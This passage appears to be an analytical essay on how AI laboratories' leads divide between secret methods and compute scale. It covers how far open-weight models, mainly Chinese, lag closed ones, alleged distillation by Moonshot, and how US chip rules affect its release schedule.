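In the second row, the order determines whether the method or the compute looks more important. Averaging the two orders, a standard convention in game theory, would attribute 74 per cent to the method in the first row, but the fitted lines give no reason to prefer this way of dividing the joint part to any other.

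In the last row, the method saves the same proportion at every size, so it is worth 5 whether B learns it before or after getting more chips, and the lead can be divided without ambiguity. The third row uses the lines that the MIT group fitted to its two Transformers. The order matters little there because the lines' exponents are close (0.089 and 0.093).

More generally, if a method's gain grows as $C^{\gamma}$ and A has $k$ times as much compute as B, the part of A's lead that can't be credited to secret methods or scale alone is a factor of $k^{\gamma}$. For a tenfold difference in compute, this factor is 2.4 for the Transformer, where $\gamma$ is 0.39, but only about 1.26 for mixture of experts, where Tian's group found a $\gamma$ of 0.1. The lead is therefore hard to divide when a secret method resembles the Transformer or the gap in compute is very large, but a rough division is reasonable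 for the modest improvements that laboratories usually find.

### Secrets are hardest to keep from large rivals

A small laboratory that stole a scale-dependent method would get less out of it than a large one.

Large rivals are also more likely to find the method themselves. Forethought makes this argument against *AI 2040*, a proposal to let training runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035 while slowing the search for better algorithms. Because the advantage of a scale-dependent method is easier to notice in larger runs, Forethought doubts that anyone could stop researchers from finding it.

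The same reasoning suggests that a company's secrecy works best against laboratories with small runs, which would have gained least from the method anyway, and weakens as a rival's runs approach the leader's in size. This is inferred from the shape of the curves. Nobody has measured how long rivals take to rediscover a secret method, because the companies involved don't say when they found it.

### Methods that everyone can read

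Many of the most valuable methods were never secret. Google published the Transformer after developing it with very little compute, and OpenAI used it for GPT-2 and GPT-3. DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have described their own methods in detail.

Once A publishes, B's deficit in the first row of the table falls from 32,000 to 24, or to 10 if measured in Transformer compute. Complementarity explains why publication doesn't make the two laboratories equal, and why A still gains more than B from the published method. It doesn't explain why companies publish, or why the company that invents a method often isn't the one that profits most from it.

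Closed laboratories can also currently read DeepSeek's reports while keeping most of their own methods secret. A follower that publishes everything therefore lets the leader use its methods at a larger scale.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the best ones come from Chinese companies, which have less access to advanced chips than their American rivals, so the gap between these models and the best closed ones is a rough test of how much secret methods and scale matter.

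*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

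How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index in the first part of 2026. In October, Barry compared models on cybersecurity tasks for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to the technology site The Decoder.

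*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tailor their training text to a public test, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag. Raschka points out that all the figures also leave out models that closed laboratories have trained but not released.

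A lag in months can be converted into a rough gap in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold to tenfold a year, effective compute grows 12- to 40-fold a year. A three-month lag is then a gap of 1.9 to 2.5 times, and a lag of six and a half months is a gap of about 4 to 7 times.

Those numbers are small compared with the two-laboratory case. At the same growth rates, a secret worth a factor of 1,300 would put a follower two to three years behind. So either the released closed models don't depend on a secret as valuable as the Transformer was, or the followers can match their scores without knowing the secret.

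The short lag is also surprising given where the chips are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If Chinese training runs used about a seventh as much compute as American ones and the methods were equally good, Chinese models would trail by six to ten months. That roughly fits the cyber figures but is longer than the lag of three or four months on general tests. The comparison is crude because companies don't divide a country's chips equally and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

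The leading follower is a large developer whose model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so its lag of three months does not show that a developer with little compute can keep up. Plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, although its developer, Amazon, runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and faces no export controls. Amazon may lack some methods, may have spent little on the training run, or may have been less willing to copy its competitors' answers. Complementarity between methods and scale is compatible with all three explanations but doesn't predict any of them.

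### Distillation

The main way to match a leader without knowing its methods or having its scale is to train on its model's outputs. The new model picks up some of the ability the leader's model gained from both, regardless of how much came from each, so this route doesn't depend on whether methods and scale are complementary.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and that OpenAI accused Moonshot-linked users of trying to extract its models' reasoning. If an exchange has about 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges total 46 billion tokens. That is 0.3 per cent of the text Moonshot used to pretrain the earlier Kimi K2, so training on these tokens would take very little compute.

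Distillation may therefore keep the difference in scores small even when the difference in methods is large. It would also help explain why the lag is longer on private tests, if the copied answers resemble the questions in public tests. No published work has measured either effect.

But it leaves the follower dependent on the leader. According to a Reuters report that Constantin summarises, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed Moonshot's work by making their models harder to copy, so Moonshot turned to the latest models from Google and Meta. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) adds that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date, partly because of the same safeguards. These accounts come from unnamed people and from competitors with a commercial interest.

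The companies accused of distillation also want scale. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a US official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling American models and using banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputes. If the official is right, Kimi K3's performance is no easier to divide than A's lead over B, because the copied answers were used to train a very large model.

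### Moonshot's need for chips

Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for data centres that supply large amounts of it to Chinese companies. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing this access entirely would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Constantin calculates that this would delay the next model, Kimi K4, to around the middle of 2027. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) had reported in July that K4 would be much larger than K3 and that Moonshot was looking for more advanced Nvidia chips to train it.

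A longer gap between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and a model falls another day behind for each day it goes without a successor. Moonshot would be about five months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and about eight months behind if it released one a year.

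Moonshot can read the published literature, has itself improved methods such as Muon, and is accused of distilling the best closed models, yet it still expects such a delay. This is good evidence that methods and copied answers don't replace chips near the frontier. It is a much weaker test of complementarity, because a laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, produces less synthetic data and trains more slowly even if all its methods are scale-independent. Both views therefore predict a delay, and distinguishing them would require checking whether Moonshot's best methods lose some of their value in the smaller runs it could still carry out. The forecast also concerns a complete loss of access, which has not happened, and Moonshot has begun looking for capacity in Europe and for Chinese chips.

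Z.ai's latest release suggests that better methods can partly substitute for scale. GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November, is based on an older model that has 750 billion parameters. The Business Times reports that Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. The smaller size is only weak evidence of a saving in training FLOP, which also depends on how many parameters each token activates and on the amount of training text. If the design helps larger models just as much, a rival with more chips could adopt it too, and Z.ai's advantage would last only as long as the design stayed secret.
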